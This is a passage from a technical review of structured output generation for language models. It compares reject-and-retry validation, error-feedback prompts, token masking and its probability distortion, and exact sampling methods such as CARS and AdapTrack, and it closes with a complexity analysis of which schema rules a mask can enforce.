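The table only partly supports the claim that reject-and-retry improves as models do. The GPT-5.6 models failed far less often than GPT-4o, but Sonnet 5 failed more often than the older Sonnet 4.6, largely because it added fences and Sonnet 4.6 never did. If the validator had ignored fences, Sonnet 5's failure rate would have fallen to 9.6%. A newer model can therefore do worse in a retry loop because of a formatting problem that a few lines of code would correct.

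Some of the failures also depended on limits that Verma had chosen. Sonnet 4.6 exceeded a length limit 18 times, often slightly, as with notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same outputs against looser limits, all 18 passed and the model's failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A limit set by a database would have to stay, but a developer who picks a round number may cause unnecessary retries.

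The schemas included four rules that compared fields, such as one requiring a count to equal the length of a list. Rules like these are a major reason to validate finished output, yet none of the 2,875 records that reached these checks broke one. Nearly all the failures broke rules about formatting, patterns, lengths or fixed lists of values, which a mask can often enforce. The study therefore shows that retries can fix most format errors, but because Verma did not test constrained decoding, it doesn't show that retries fix them better.

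### Violations hidden by a fence

Verma's main finding concerns the 681 outputs that failed because of a fence, only 48.0% of which were valid after Verma removed the fences. The other 354 also broke the schema, 327 of them by violating a length limit. The parser had stopped at the fence, so the error messages sent back to the model didn't include the schema violations. These messages made up 32% of all the retry messages in the study.

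The effect is clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5. It put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts, although the prompt had forbidden fences. After the parse error, 240 of the second attempts passed. Verma's breakdown shows that 261 of the first attempts were valid apart from the fence, so removing it with a line of code would have fixed more records than calling the model again did.

Retries eventually repaired 451 of the 475 steps. The study's totals imply that 144 steps needed a fourth attempt. No third attempt had a fence, so every error message at that point reported a length violation. Of those fourth attempts, 120 passed. This suggests that Haiku could usually shorten a text once a message identified the problem, although Verma did not compare these results with retries that lacked the message.

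The other 24 steps used up their retries, and all ended on a length violation. In each step, the text inside the first attempt's fence had already broken the same limit, as did every later attempt. But in 23 of the 24, the model received only one message about length, just before its last attempt, because the earlier messages were about the fence. Verma proposes removing the fence first, validating what remains and basing the error message on that result, but did not test the change.

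Hidden violations can also mislead a developer who is comparing prompts. When Verma gave Haiku examples of correct and incorrect formatting, the share of attempts with fences fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, but the share failing mainly on length rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. The new prompt seemed to make the model write longer text. Once Verma included the violations under fences, the length figures were 37.8% and 36.9%, so there was no sign of an increase. (The comparison is rough, because the prompts didn't run on matched sets of questions.)

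These results come from one researcher, who also wrote the schemas and the program that classified the failures. The questions were the first in each dataset, not a random sample, and Haiku produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Verma didn't check whether the accepted answers were correct. Every retry included an error message, so the effect of the message can't be separated from that of another attempt.

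### What the next prompt should contain

Lee and colleagues compared resampling with feedback-based retry on the same schemas. With GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, feedback raised coverage by about 4 to 6 percentage points on the two hardest groups of schemas from GitHub. On the other groups, the gain was at most 2.5 points and often close to zero.

Feedback can also make retries less successful. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma (2026) tested small models on 378 programming tasks with up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks with resampling, but 68.8% when the prompt included its failed program and the test results. It also solved 68.8% when told only that the program was wrong. Resampling still did better at 3 billion parameters, and the methods were roughly tied at 7 billion.

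The likely cause is that the models copied their failed programs. When the prompt included the failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% under resampling. Copying is a problem when a program takes the wrong approach, but the best correction to an invoice with one bad field is a near copy. This may be why feedback helped with JSON schemas and hurt with code, though the models also differed.

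Models also copy their errors in tasks other than programming. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of models on search tasks, used native structured output or a local equivalent to enforce the format, so the remaining errors were requests that the task didn't allow. The researchers first retried silently, up to 20 times per task, and added an error message only if that failed. They found silent retries more effective because a model shown its error often repeated the same request.

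The wording of the error message also matters. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) gave two small models 50 text-based games and allowed four calls per game. They compared raw errors, such as "Command 1 is not admissible", with messages that added the rejected command and its position, and with messages that also listed up to 12 commands the game would accept.

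| Message after a failed attempt | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 28% | 16% |
| Position and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Position, rejected command and allowed commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same details as named JSON fields | 72% | 58% |

Almost all of the gain came from listing the alternatives, and it made little difference whether the list was in prose or JSON. With the raw error, raising the limit from four calls to eight produced no extra wins on a subset of 15 games. For an invoice with `€` in the currency field, the equivalent message would list the permitted codes. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the games, because a prompt that includes the schema already contains that list. For a total that doesn't add up, there is no short list of correct answers to include in the message.

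Models sometimes keep breaking a rule even when the error message states it precisely. In Amit Verma's study, GPT-4o mini's only incomplete run failed on an identifier rule that the original prompt had left out. Each error message gave the required pattern, but the model broke it on every retry. In the word game in *Less Is More*, the retry message gave the rejected word's length and the required length, and the prompt included an example of a word that was too long. The model still got the length wrong about 10–15% of the time, so the developer took the words from a fixed list and had the model write only the hints.

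## The case for rejecting bad continuations during generation

When valid outputs are rare, a retry loop may write and discard many outputs before one passes. A mask avoids that waste, but it changes how likely the model is to write one valid output rather than another. A third group of researchers argues for methods in between, which check the text as the model writes it and then correct the probabilities of the remaining choices. Loris D'Antoni and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who co-wrote the defense of plain retries in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, also worked on several of the methods below.

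### How a mask changes the probabilities

Suppose an output has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After either one, only one second token is valid, and its probability is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

Suppose a model begins its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Each beginning has one valid ending, which the model writes 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Without a mask, the model writes the valid A output in 0.9% of attempts (0.9 × 0.01) and the valid B output in 9% (0.1 × 0.9). A mask allows both beginnings, since each can lead to a valid output, and then forces the model to write the valid ending. As a result, 90% of masked outputs are the A output, even though the unmasked model is ten times as likely to write the B output.

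The correct shares come from the constrained distribution, which is the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to valid ones and rescaled to sum to one. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model writes the complete output $x$, and $\alpha$ is the acceptance rate, then for every valid $x$

$$p_{\text{valid}}(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{\text{valid } y} p(y)$$

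Here $\alpha$ is 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099, so A should begin 9.1% of valid outputs and B 90.9%.

A mask rescales at every token instead of once at the end. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step $i$, given the earlier tokens of $x$. The masked distribution is

$$q(x) = \prod_i \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{Z_i(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_i Z_i(x)}$$

The constrained distribution divides $p(x)$ by the same number for every output, while the mask divides it by a number that depends on the path taken to reach the output. If that path passes through a point where the mask blocks nearly all the probability, the divisor is small and the output becomes too likely. In the example, the mask's divisor is 0.01 for the A output and 0.9 for the B output.

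Blocking a lot of probability does no harm if every output loses the same share. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened every first attempt in Amit Verma's study with a Markdown fence. A mask would block the fence at the first token, before any two outputs had diverged, so renormalizing at that token would divide every output's probability by the same small number. Resampling would hardly ever succeed with such a model, but masking the fence wouldn't favor one valid record over another.

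The distortion can be large in practice. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the Mixtral model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then added a rule that allowed only `00000` and the sixteen five-digit strings beginning with 1. When a mask enforced the rule, only 30% of outputs ended in 1. The model chose 0 first about half the time, after which the mask allowed only `00000`. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers the same rule for a model with no preference among the 17 strings. Such a model should produce `00000` in one of every 17 outputs, but with masking it does so in half of them.

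To sample correctly from left to right, a program would have to weight each token by the chance that a valid ending follows it. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. If $c(u)$ is its value for a partial output $u$, the correct probability of the next token $v$ is

$$p_{\text{valid}}(v \mid u) = p(v \mid u)\,\frac{c(uv)}{c(u)}$$

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) identifies this formula as Doob's h-transform, a standard tool of probability theory. A mask in effect replaces $c$ with 1 wherever $c$ is above zero, so a 1% chance of a valid ending counts the same as a 90% chance.

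Computing $c$ exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid endings, and a conventional model has to run on each ending to compute its probability. (Dang and Ermon's method can compute the sum for diffusion models because those models predict the blank positions independently of one another.) *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes exact generation as "generally intractable".

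Resampling gets the right distribution without computing $c$. Each attempt produces a particular valid output $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and passes with probability $\alpha$, so an accepted output is $x$ with probability $p(x)/\alpha$. But in the example only 9.9% of attempts pass, so each success takes about ten attempts on average. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't bias the accepted outputs, but with a limit of three the program would return nothing 73% of the time. The guarantee of the right distribution also requires every attempt to start from the same prompt, so it doesn't apply to retry with feedback, which changes the prompt after each failure.

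### Learning from earlier outputs

Park and colleagues proposed the first algorithm that starts as ordinary masking and converges on the constrained distribution. They call it ASAp, for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures. At the start, it sets $c$ to 1 for every partial output that the mask allows. After each finished output, it works backwards from the last token and replaces each estimate along the way with a better one:

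$$\tilde c(u) = \sum_v p(v \mid u)\,\tilde c(uv)$$

Blocked tokens count as zero in this sum. The estimates are never too low, and they fall toward the true values as ASAp produces more outputs.

In the example, the first output probably begins with A. The mask for the second token shows that 99% of the probability after A is invalid, so the estimate for A drops from 1 to 0.01. The next output begins with A with probability 8.3%, close to the correct 9.1%. But if the first output begins with B, the estimate for B falls to 0.9 while the estimate for A stays at 1. The probability of A rises from 90% to 90.9%, so the correction makes the distribution slightly worse until the program tries A.

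Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 30 small programming problems and six sentence-parsing problems, producing 2,000 outputs for each. On one string-handling problem, 1,588 of ASAp's outputs were correct, compared with 12 under plain masking. On another, ASAp produced 69 correct outputs and masking produced 363, because ASAp was still far from the constrained distribution and masking happened to favor the most likely answer. On some problems, ASAp got little closer to that distribution even after 2,000 outputs. The two methods solved nearly the same set of problems, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that ASAp did not strongly affect whether a problem was solved.

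ASAp is slow because it can only correct for errors it has already found. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this works when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When there are many different errors, their number grows exponentially with the length of the output, and ASAp has to find them one at a time.

### Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a method that keeps a record of errors much like ASAp's but drops the mask. The model writes each attempt from the choices not yet ruled out, and CARS rejects the attempt if it is invalid. The errors recorded from each attempt make the next one more likely to pass.

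CARS stores invalid beginnings in a trie, a tree in which texts that start the same way share a branch. For each partial output $u$ in the trie, it stores $p_u$, the probability that the model will continue from $u$ without producing any of the recorded invalid beginnings. Every $p_u$ starts at 1.

Suppose the invalid tokens after A are X, with probability 0.60, and Y, with probability 0.39, and the first attempt is AX. Plain resampling would discard AX without recording it. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, would record AX and never generate it again, which removes 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 of the total probability. CARS also uses the grammar engine to find the other invalid tokens at each position in the attempt, so it would record AY too and remove 0.9 × (0.60 + 0.39) = 0.891. It records these invalid alternatives even when an attempt succeeds.

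CARS then passes the loss up the tree. The value for A falls from 1 to 0.01. The value for the empty output, where every attempt starts, falls to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. On the next attempt, CARS chooses token $v$ after $u$ with probability

$$p(v \mid u)\,\frac{p_{uv}}{p_u}$$

This gives A 8.3% and B 91.7%. An attempt that begins with B can still end badly, because CARS has not yet checked the continuations of B. But the acceptance rate has risen from 9.9% to 90.8% after a single failure.

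CARS also returns valid outputs in exactly the right proportions. On this second attempt, it writes the valid A output with probability 8.3% and the valid B output with probability 82.6%, which is the correct ratio of one to ten. In general, removing errors from the trie divides the probability of every remaining output by the same number, so the ratios between valid outputs stay the same. The final check then rejects any remaining invalid outputs. ASAp has the same estimates at this stage, but it masks the ending after B, so it returns B 91.7% of the time, slightly too often.

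Parys and colleagues tested CARS on tasks that need many valid outputs and on one that needs a single answer per question. The table shows how many attempts each exact method needed.

| Task | Resampling | Adaptive rejection sampling | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 XML test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 440 |
| 100 molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| Answers to 1,034 database questions | 2,126 | 1,435 | 1,146 |

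The XML files were seeds for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by feeding a program thousands of mutated inputs. Seeds must be valid, or the program rejects them immediately, and varied, or they all exercise the same code. After an hour of fuzzing, seeds from CARS reached about 7,985 lines of code, compared with 7,115 for seeds generated with a mask. An approximate method reached 7,965, so most of the benefit didn't depend on exactness. CARS failed on one fuzzing task, generating database test scripts with the grammar in the prompt. No exact method produced 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts. With Llama-3.1-8B, only a simpler version of CARS that learns about first tokens succeeded, which is odd because CARS rules out everything the simpler version does.

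For molecules, the grammar covered the notation and the chemical class, and the results were checked with separate chemistry software. The software could parse 87% of the molecules from CARS and 70% of those from a mask. The diversity scores, 0.85 for CARS and 0.82 for the mask, were too close to tell apart given the variation between runs.

On the database questions, which came from Spider, CARS answered 57.8% correctly, plain resampling 57.6%, and masking 52.5%. Resampling took about two attempts per question, while CARS averaged 1.11. The first attempt in CARS is ordinary sampling, so these averages imply that the first attempt failed on roughly a tenth of the questions, and that resampling needed about ten extra attempts on each of them. This fits the earlier evidence that failures cluster on certain prompts, which are the ones where recording errors is useful.

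CARS helps most with prefix-checkable rules, where a program can tell from a partial output whether any valid completion remains. Parys and colleagues found the largest gains where fewer than about half of free attempts passed and the grammar allowed only a few tokens at each step. CARS doesn't need to check every position, so it could use a grammar engine for the invoice's format and leave the rule about the total to the validator. Its accepted records would still follow the constrained distribution. But a wrong total would rule out little beyond that one record, so CARS would be hardly better than resampling for such errors.

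### Rejecting single tokens and weighting drafts

A program can also reject individual tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model draws a token and a program checks it. If the token fails, the program removes it from the candidates and draws again. The accepted token has the same distribution as under a mask, but the program usually checks only two or three tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The rule can therefore be any program that can test a partial output, even one too slow to run on 100,000 tokens at every step. On a pattern-matching test, the method took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking, and had similar accuracy.

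Because the distribution is the same, so is the distortion. To correct it, the program needs $Z$, the share of probability that the check allows, which it can't add up exactly without checking every token. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it from the rejections. After accepting a token, the program keeps drawing until it finds a second acceptable one, which it uses only for the estimate. If the tokens rejected before the first acceptance had total probability $\psi$, and the program made $n$ rejections in all, the estimate is

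$$\hat Z = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1}$$

For the invoice's currency field, suppose the program rejects `€`, which had probability 0.30, and then draws two acceptable tokens in a row. The estimate is 0.70 / 2 = 0.35, although the true value is 0.70. Single estimates are noisy, but Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimates are right on average.

Loula and colleagues use the estimates in sequential Monte Carlo to control language models, building on a 2023 framework by Lew and colleagues. The program writes several drafts in parallel and gives each a weight, which it multiplies by $Z$ at every token. Occasionally it drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones. With ten drafts in the A and B example, about nine begin with A and one with B. After the second token, each A draft has a weight of 0.01 and the B draft has 0.9. The nine A drafts together hold 0.09 of the total 0.99, or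 9.1%, which is the correct share. But 35% of the time none of the ten drafts begins with B, so reweighting can't correct the proportions. Using more drafts makes this less likely.

Lipkin and colleagues compared these methods using 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The planning task was to translate a described goal into a formal language.

| Method | Valid JSON | Correct planning goals |
|---|---|---|
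| No constraint | 68.3% | 3.2% |
| Token rejection without weights | 78.1% | 18.0% |
| Ten whole outputs, invalid ones discarded | 84.5% | 20.5% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, ten drafts, rule used only as a filter | 86.6% | 47.9% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with weighted rejection, five drafts | 90.3% | 52.8% |

The second row stays below 100% for JSON because the checker could detect only some violations in a partial document, so the model could still enter a dead end. On two other tasks, the check allowed a partial output only if it could still be completed validly, and the weights did not improve the scores. The score for molecules was 0.568 with or without them. Much of the advantage in the table therefore probably comes from abandoning dead ends, which a complete mask would have prevented.

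### Rewriting part of an output

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, starts with a finished output and keeps revising it. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, begin with a masked output $w$, cut it at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest under the mask. If $g(w' \mid w)$ is the probability of proposing the new version $w'$ from $w$, the program accepts it with probability

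$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(w')\,g(w \mid w')}{p(w)\,g(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

and otherwise keeps the old version. The unknown acceptance rate $\alpha$ cancels out of the fraction. Every version is valid, and the distribution gets closer to the constrained one with each step.

It may converge slowly. In the simplest variant, the model rewrites the whole output at each step. In the A and B example, this variant accepts every proposed move from A to B but only one in 90 proposed moves from B to A. A's share therefore falls from 90% toward 9.1%, but it is still 34% after ten steps.

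Ten MCMC steps were enough to help with fuzzing. Only two of 500 unconstrained attempts at a database test script satisfied the grammar, so resampling was impractical. Seeds from the best MCMC variant reached 33.7% of the database program's branches, the points where its code can take different paths, compared with 28.3% for seeds generated with masking. However, the MCMC variants furthest from the constrained distribution reached slightly more branches than the others. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the best variant explored variations of the same output, which may suit a fuzzer better than a faithful sample does.

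Backtracking revises the output before it is finished. *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) lets a developer move through a partial output by units of its grammar, such as a sentence or a column name. If a model writing a database query names a column that doesn't exist, the program can step back and rewrite only that name. Compared with a grammar mask alone, this improved accuracy on database queries by 18.5% on average. To stop the model from generating the same name again, IterGen lowers the probability of tokens it has already rejected. This penalty saves time but changes the model's output distribution, and no later step corrects the change.

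*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) backtracks with a probability chosen to avoid that problem. In its example, a programmer needs the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, a name the library no longer has, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. A mask lets the model begin with `matrix`, because other valid names start that way, and then blocks `rank`. As a result, the model writes `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time.

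When AdapTrack reaches the blocked `rank`, it recalculates the probabilities of the choices that led there. The probability of starting with `matrix` should have been about 0.55%, not 60.46%, so AdapTrack keeps `matrix` with a probability of only 0.91% and otherwise goes back and chooses a different start. In the A and B example, A's final probability across all branches of this procedure is 9.1%, exactly its share of the constrained distribution.

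Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 functions from the programming library TensorFlow whose names got a longer prefix in the newer version. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B completed 10.98% of the new names correctly with a mask and 50.60% with AdapTrack. They designed the test to provoke the problem, so ordinary code should benefit less. On 1,000 real files that used these functions, StarCoder2 7B had the largest relative gain, from 29.8% to 41.4%.

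### Training the model to suit the grammar

All of these corrections add computation during generation. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model in advance to do well under a particular grammar. The model generates several answers to each training input with the grammar mask applied, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask. One score is the probability of the answer given the input, which penalizes valid answers to which the original model assigns low probability. The other is the probability of the input given the answer, which penalizes generic answers that could fit any input. Training then raises the probability of answers that score better than the others for the same input, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

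The experiments used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for translation into a written form of sign language, classification of scientific abstracts and extraction of names. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained model under the same mask. The trained model takes the most likely allowed token at each step, so it needs no more generation than ordinary masking. On translation, the trained 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.554 on a standard 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.339 for plain masking and 0.236 for sequential Monte Carlo, which generated about ten times as much text.

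Beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial outputs and extends them all, remained a strong alternative. On name extraction with the 8-billion-parameter model, beam search without any training scored 85.7%, while the model trained with GrammarRL scored 78.7%. GrammarRL also does not reproduce the original model's probabilities, since it rewards answers that the frozen copy scores well. If the grammar changes, the training has to start again, so GrammarRL poorly suits a company that often adds fields to its invoice schema.

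### When exact sampling matters

The argument for exactness is strongest when a program needs many different outputs from one prompt, as in fuzzing or a search for new molecules. A mask that overproduces one kind of output will do so in every batch. Each attempt also improves later ones, so the work of learning about errors is spread over hundreds of outputs. The near tie between CARS and MCMC on XML seeds suggests that an approximation may be good enough even then.

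A program that reads invoices can reuse the invalid beginnings it has already found, since the schema stays the same. But each invoice is a new prompt, so the probabilities stored in the trie no longer apply. The program also needs only one correct record per invoice, so it doesn't benefit from sampling answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, and at temperature zero it doesn't sample at all.

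The distortion can still hurt a single answer. In the A and B example, a mask at temperature zero always returns the A output, although the model gives the B output ten times the probability. Li and colleagues' result for DeepSeek Coder also came from taking the most likely token at each step. In these cases, a program needs to recover from a bad start, and beam search or backtracking can help it do so without reproducing the whole distribution. Exact samples aren't always more accurate, because they are only as good as the model's probabilities. Researchers still disagree about how much the distortion reduces accuracy on ordinary tasks.

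The acceptance rate $\alpha$ limits how much masking can distort probabilities. No $Z$ is greater than 1, so masking never pushes the probability of a valid output below $p(x)$, which is $\alpha$ times its correct share. Masking can therefore move the probability of any result, such as the currency being EUR, by at most $1-\alpha$ from its correct value. In the A and B example, the limit is 90 percentage points and the actual change is 81. If 93% of unconstrained attempts at a prompt pass, the change can't exceed seven points.

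Better models therefore weaken the case for these methods, because a high acceptance rate leaves little distortion to correct and few retries to avoid. But a model that passes 93% of the time overall may almost never pass on a few schemas, and on those the limit allows nearly any amount of distortion.

### What each method needs from the model

Most of these methods need access to more than the text a model outputs. A developer who runs a model with downloadable weights can read the probability of every token and change how the software picks the next one. Someone using a model through an API may not be able to do either.

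| Method | Follows the constrained distribution? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | No | Control over each token choice |
| Resampling | Yes | Finished text |
| ASAp | After enough outputs | Token probabilities and control over each choice |
| CARS | Yes, from the first output | Token probabilities and control over each choice |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with weighted rejection | More closely with more drafts | Token probabilities and control over each choice |
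| MCMC | More closely with more steps | Masked outputs and their probabilities with and without the mask |
| IterGen | No | Control over each token choice and the ability to step back |
| AdapTrack | Yes, among the outputs it explores | Token probabilities and the ability to step back |
| GrammarRL | No | The ability to train the model |

Resampling is the only exact method in the table that works with an API that returns only text. A provider could run CARS or AdapTrack on its own servers and offer the result as native structured output. Otherwise, these methods are mainly available to developers who run their own models. The experiments above all used such models, most of them with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Smaller models also tend to have lower acceptance rates, so the developers who can use these methods often have the most to gain from them.

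## Which rules each method can enforce in principle

Every method above that works during generation must test whether an unfinished output can still be completed without breaking the rule. This test is simple for some rules, slow for others, and impossible for a few. Reject-and-retry needs only a program that takes a finished output and halts with an answer, so in principle it can enforce more rules. The number of additional rules depends partly on the developer's choices, such as the order of the fields.

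### Finished and unfinished outputs

Let $L$ be the set of valid outputs. A validator tests whether an output $s$ is in $L$. A mask needs a test for the prefix language, which Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define as

$$L^p = \{\, s : \text{there is some } s' \text{ with } ss' \in L \,\}$$

Here $ss'$ means $s$ followed by $s'$, which may be empty. After the partial output $s$, an exact mask allows a token $t$ only when $st$ is in $L^p$, and the end token only when $s$ is in $L$. A rule is prefix-checkable if a program can carry out this test. Existing checkers usually can't do so. A compiler rejects an unfinished program even if more code would make it valid, so the mature compilers and validators that Lee and colleagues want to reuse can't simply be used to check tokens during sampling.

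Some rules are easy to check on finished output but hard or impossible to enforce with an exact mask. Suppose a record must contain three whole numbers, positive or negative, whose cubes add up to 42. A validator needs only a few multiplications, but an exact mask depends on whether such numbers exist. Nobody knew that until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution with 17 digits in each number. No program can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has whole-number solutions. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChopChop* that a similar problem arises with code. Testing whether an unfinished program can still become a valid one can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always answers correctly, even when every finished program is easy to check.

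JSON Schema is a less extreme case. According to *JSON* (2017), a theoretical study of the format, checking a document against a schema takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. If the schema uses `uniqueItems`, which requires all items in a list to differ, the time grows with the square of the document's size. Computing an exact mask for the first token, however, requires determining whether the schema allows any document at all. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for schemas that refer to themselves, even without `uniqueItems`. Any correct algorithm therefore needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the schema in the worst case, though many real schemas are much easier.

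A length limit makes the undecidable cases decidable, because a program could try every continuation that fits and run the validator on each. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 400 tokens left, there are $10^{2000}$ continuations. In practice, masking can enforce a rule only if there is a known way to tell whether a valid continuation exists without trying them all.

The mask may rely on an approximate test of whether a partial output can still be completed validly. Nagy and colleagues call a test sound if every partial output it accepts has a valid completion, and complete if it accepts every partial output that has one. An unsound test can let the model start an output that has no valid completion, while an incomplete test prevents it from writing some valid outputs. A validator at the end can catch invalid outputs that an unsound test let through, but it can't recover valid outputs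 that the mask blocked.

### Rules from easy to hard

| Rule | Example | What a mask has to track | Test on the finished output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list or pattern | Currency, invoice number | A state in a finite automaton | Simple |
| Nesting | Bundles inside line items | A stack | Simple |
| Length or numeric bound | At most 50 line items | A count, a remainder or the digits so far | Simple |
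| Relation between fields | Total equals the sum of the items, due date after issue date | Earlier values and, for some field orders, a search | Usually simple |
| Agreement with the source | Supplier name occurs in the invoice | The places in the source that match so far | Simple for matching text |
| Type-correct code | A function returns a string | Names, types and a search for possible endings | Run the compiler |
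| Program behaviour | A function sorts every list | No general method | Tests on chosen inputs |
| Truth | The supplier delivered the paper | No method | No method |

A mask could enforce all six invoice rules, because they all fall within the first five rows of the table. JSON Schema has no keyword for three of them, but a mask doesn't have to be built from a JSON Schema. Amit Verma's claim that Pydantic rules comparing several fields "cannot be enforced at decoding time" is true only of engines that take their rules from a schema. For example, a mask needs only a counter to enforce Verma's rule that a count must equal the length of a list, provided that the count comes after the list.

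The supplier rule, which requires the supplier's name to appear in the invoice, is also easy to enforce with a mask. If a name appears in the invoice, so does every beginning of it, so the mask can allow any token that keeps the partial name matching some part of the text. The engine needs a new index for every invoice, but the index grows only in proportion to the invoice's length. The rule is weak, because it also accepts the customer's name, which appears in the invoice too.

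### Bounds and context-free grammars

A finite automaton, which is weaker than a context-free grammar, can enforce the JSON Schema keywords `minimum`, `maximum`, `multipleOf` and `minLength`, because the schema fixes the number in each keyword in advance. Lee and colleagues, who describe masking as "theoretically limited to context-free grammars", are therefore mostly wrong to include these four among the keywords beyond such grammars.

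An example schema in llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* requires an age between 0 and 150. This regular expression matches exactly those whole numbers:

```
0|[1-9][0-9]?|1[0-4][0-9]|150
```

To allow only multiples of 7, the automaton stores the remainder when the number so far is divided by 7. If the remainder is $r$ and the next digit is $d$, the new remainder is $(10r+d) \bmod 7$. Reading 364 gives remainders of 3, 1 and 0, so the number may end there. A minimum length of 20 characters needs 21 states, one for each count from zero to 20. The company .txt's *Supported features* page lists `minimum`, `maximum` and, for integers, `multipleOf` among the keywords its engine enforces.

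Lee and colleagues are right in one narrow case, when numbers are written with exponents. JSON allows a model to write 150 as `1.5e2`, `0.000015e7`, or a similar form with any number of zeros. To compare such a number with a bound, the engine has to match the count of zeros against the exponent, and no context-free grammar can do that for numbers of every length. An engine can avoid the problem by allowing only ordinary decimal notation, which can still express every value.

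The more serious obstacle is the size of the automaton, which Lee and colleagues list as a separate problem. If invoices in pounds need a tax number and other invoices don't, the automaton needs two copies of every state between the currency and the tax number, one for pounds and one for everything else. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions of this kind can require 1,024 copies. If a record's 20 fields may come in any order, the automaton also has to track which of about a million combinations of fields the model has already written.

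Context-free grammars cannot express some rules. One is that two strings of unlimited length must be equal, as when a billing address has to repeat the delivery address. Another is `uniqueItems`, which requires every item in a list to be different. Baazizi and colleagues cite a proof that tree automata, the usual machines for nested data, cannot express it either. Ordinary code can still enforce both rules easily by masking tokens. The program can store the delivery address and force the model to copy it, or compare each list item with the earlier ones and block the token that would complete a duplicate.

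A mask can therefore enforce rules that go beyond any grammar, since it needs only a program that tests partial outputs. For example, to check the sum of fifty line items of less than €10,000 each, an automaton would need a separate state for each of about 50 million possible running totals in cents, while a program can keep the total in a single variable.

### Why field order matters

In the invoice record, the total comes after the line items. Once the model has written amounts of 520.00 and 35.00, the program can add them and block everything except `555.00`. Likewise, once the model has written an issue date of 2 November 2026, the program can check the due date against it digit by digit and block any date that isn't later.

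The mask can enforce a total that comes before the items if the model may write any positive amounts. It only has to keep the running sum from exceeding the total, and the last item can make up the difference.

The test gets harder if each item must come from a fixed price list and can appear only once. Suppose the prices are €520, €310, €210, €90 and €35, and the model has already written a total of €555. It can continue with 520 and 35, or with 310, 210 and 35. If it begins with 90, the remaining items must add up to 465, and no combination of the other prices does. The mask therefore has to block 90, and computing it requires checking whether the other prices can make up the rest of the total.

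This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A program can still solve it for an ordinary invoice by building a table of the possible sums. With 100 products and a total of €555.00, the table has about 5.6 million entries, one for each combination of product and number of cents. The table grows in proportion to the total, so it becomes impractical only when the amounts have many digits.

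Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that no shortcut of this kind exists for some rules, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. In their construction, the output contains a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, which a validator can check quickly. But a model that could write only valid outputs would have to avoid every puzzle without a solution, so its token probabilities would show which puzzles are solvable. The proof is based on an argument in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020).

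Reversing the order can remove the difficulty. Suppose the puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A is true or B is false". If the model writes the variables' values first, the mask can check each condition against them as the model writes it.

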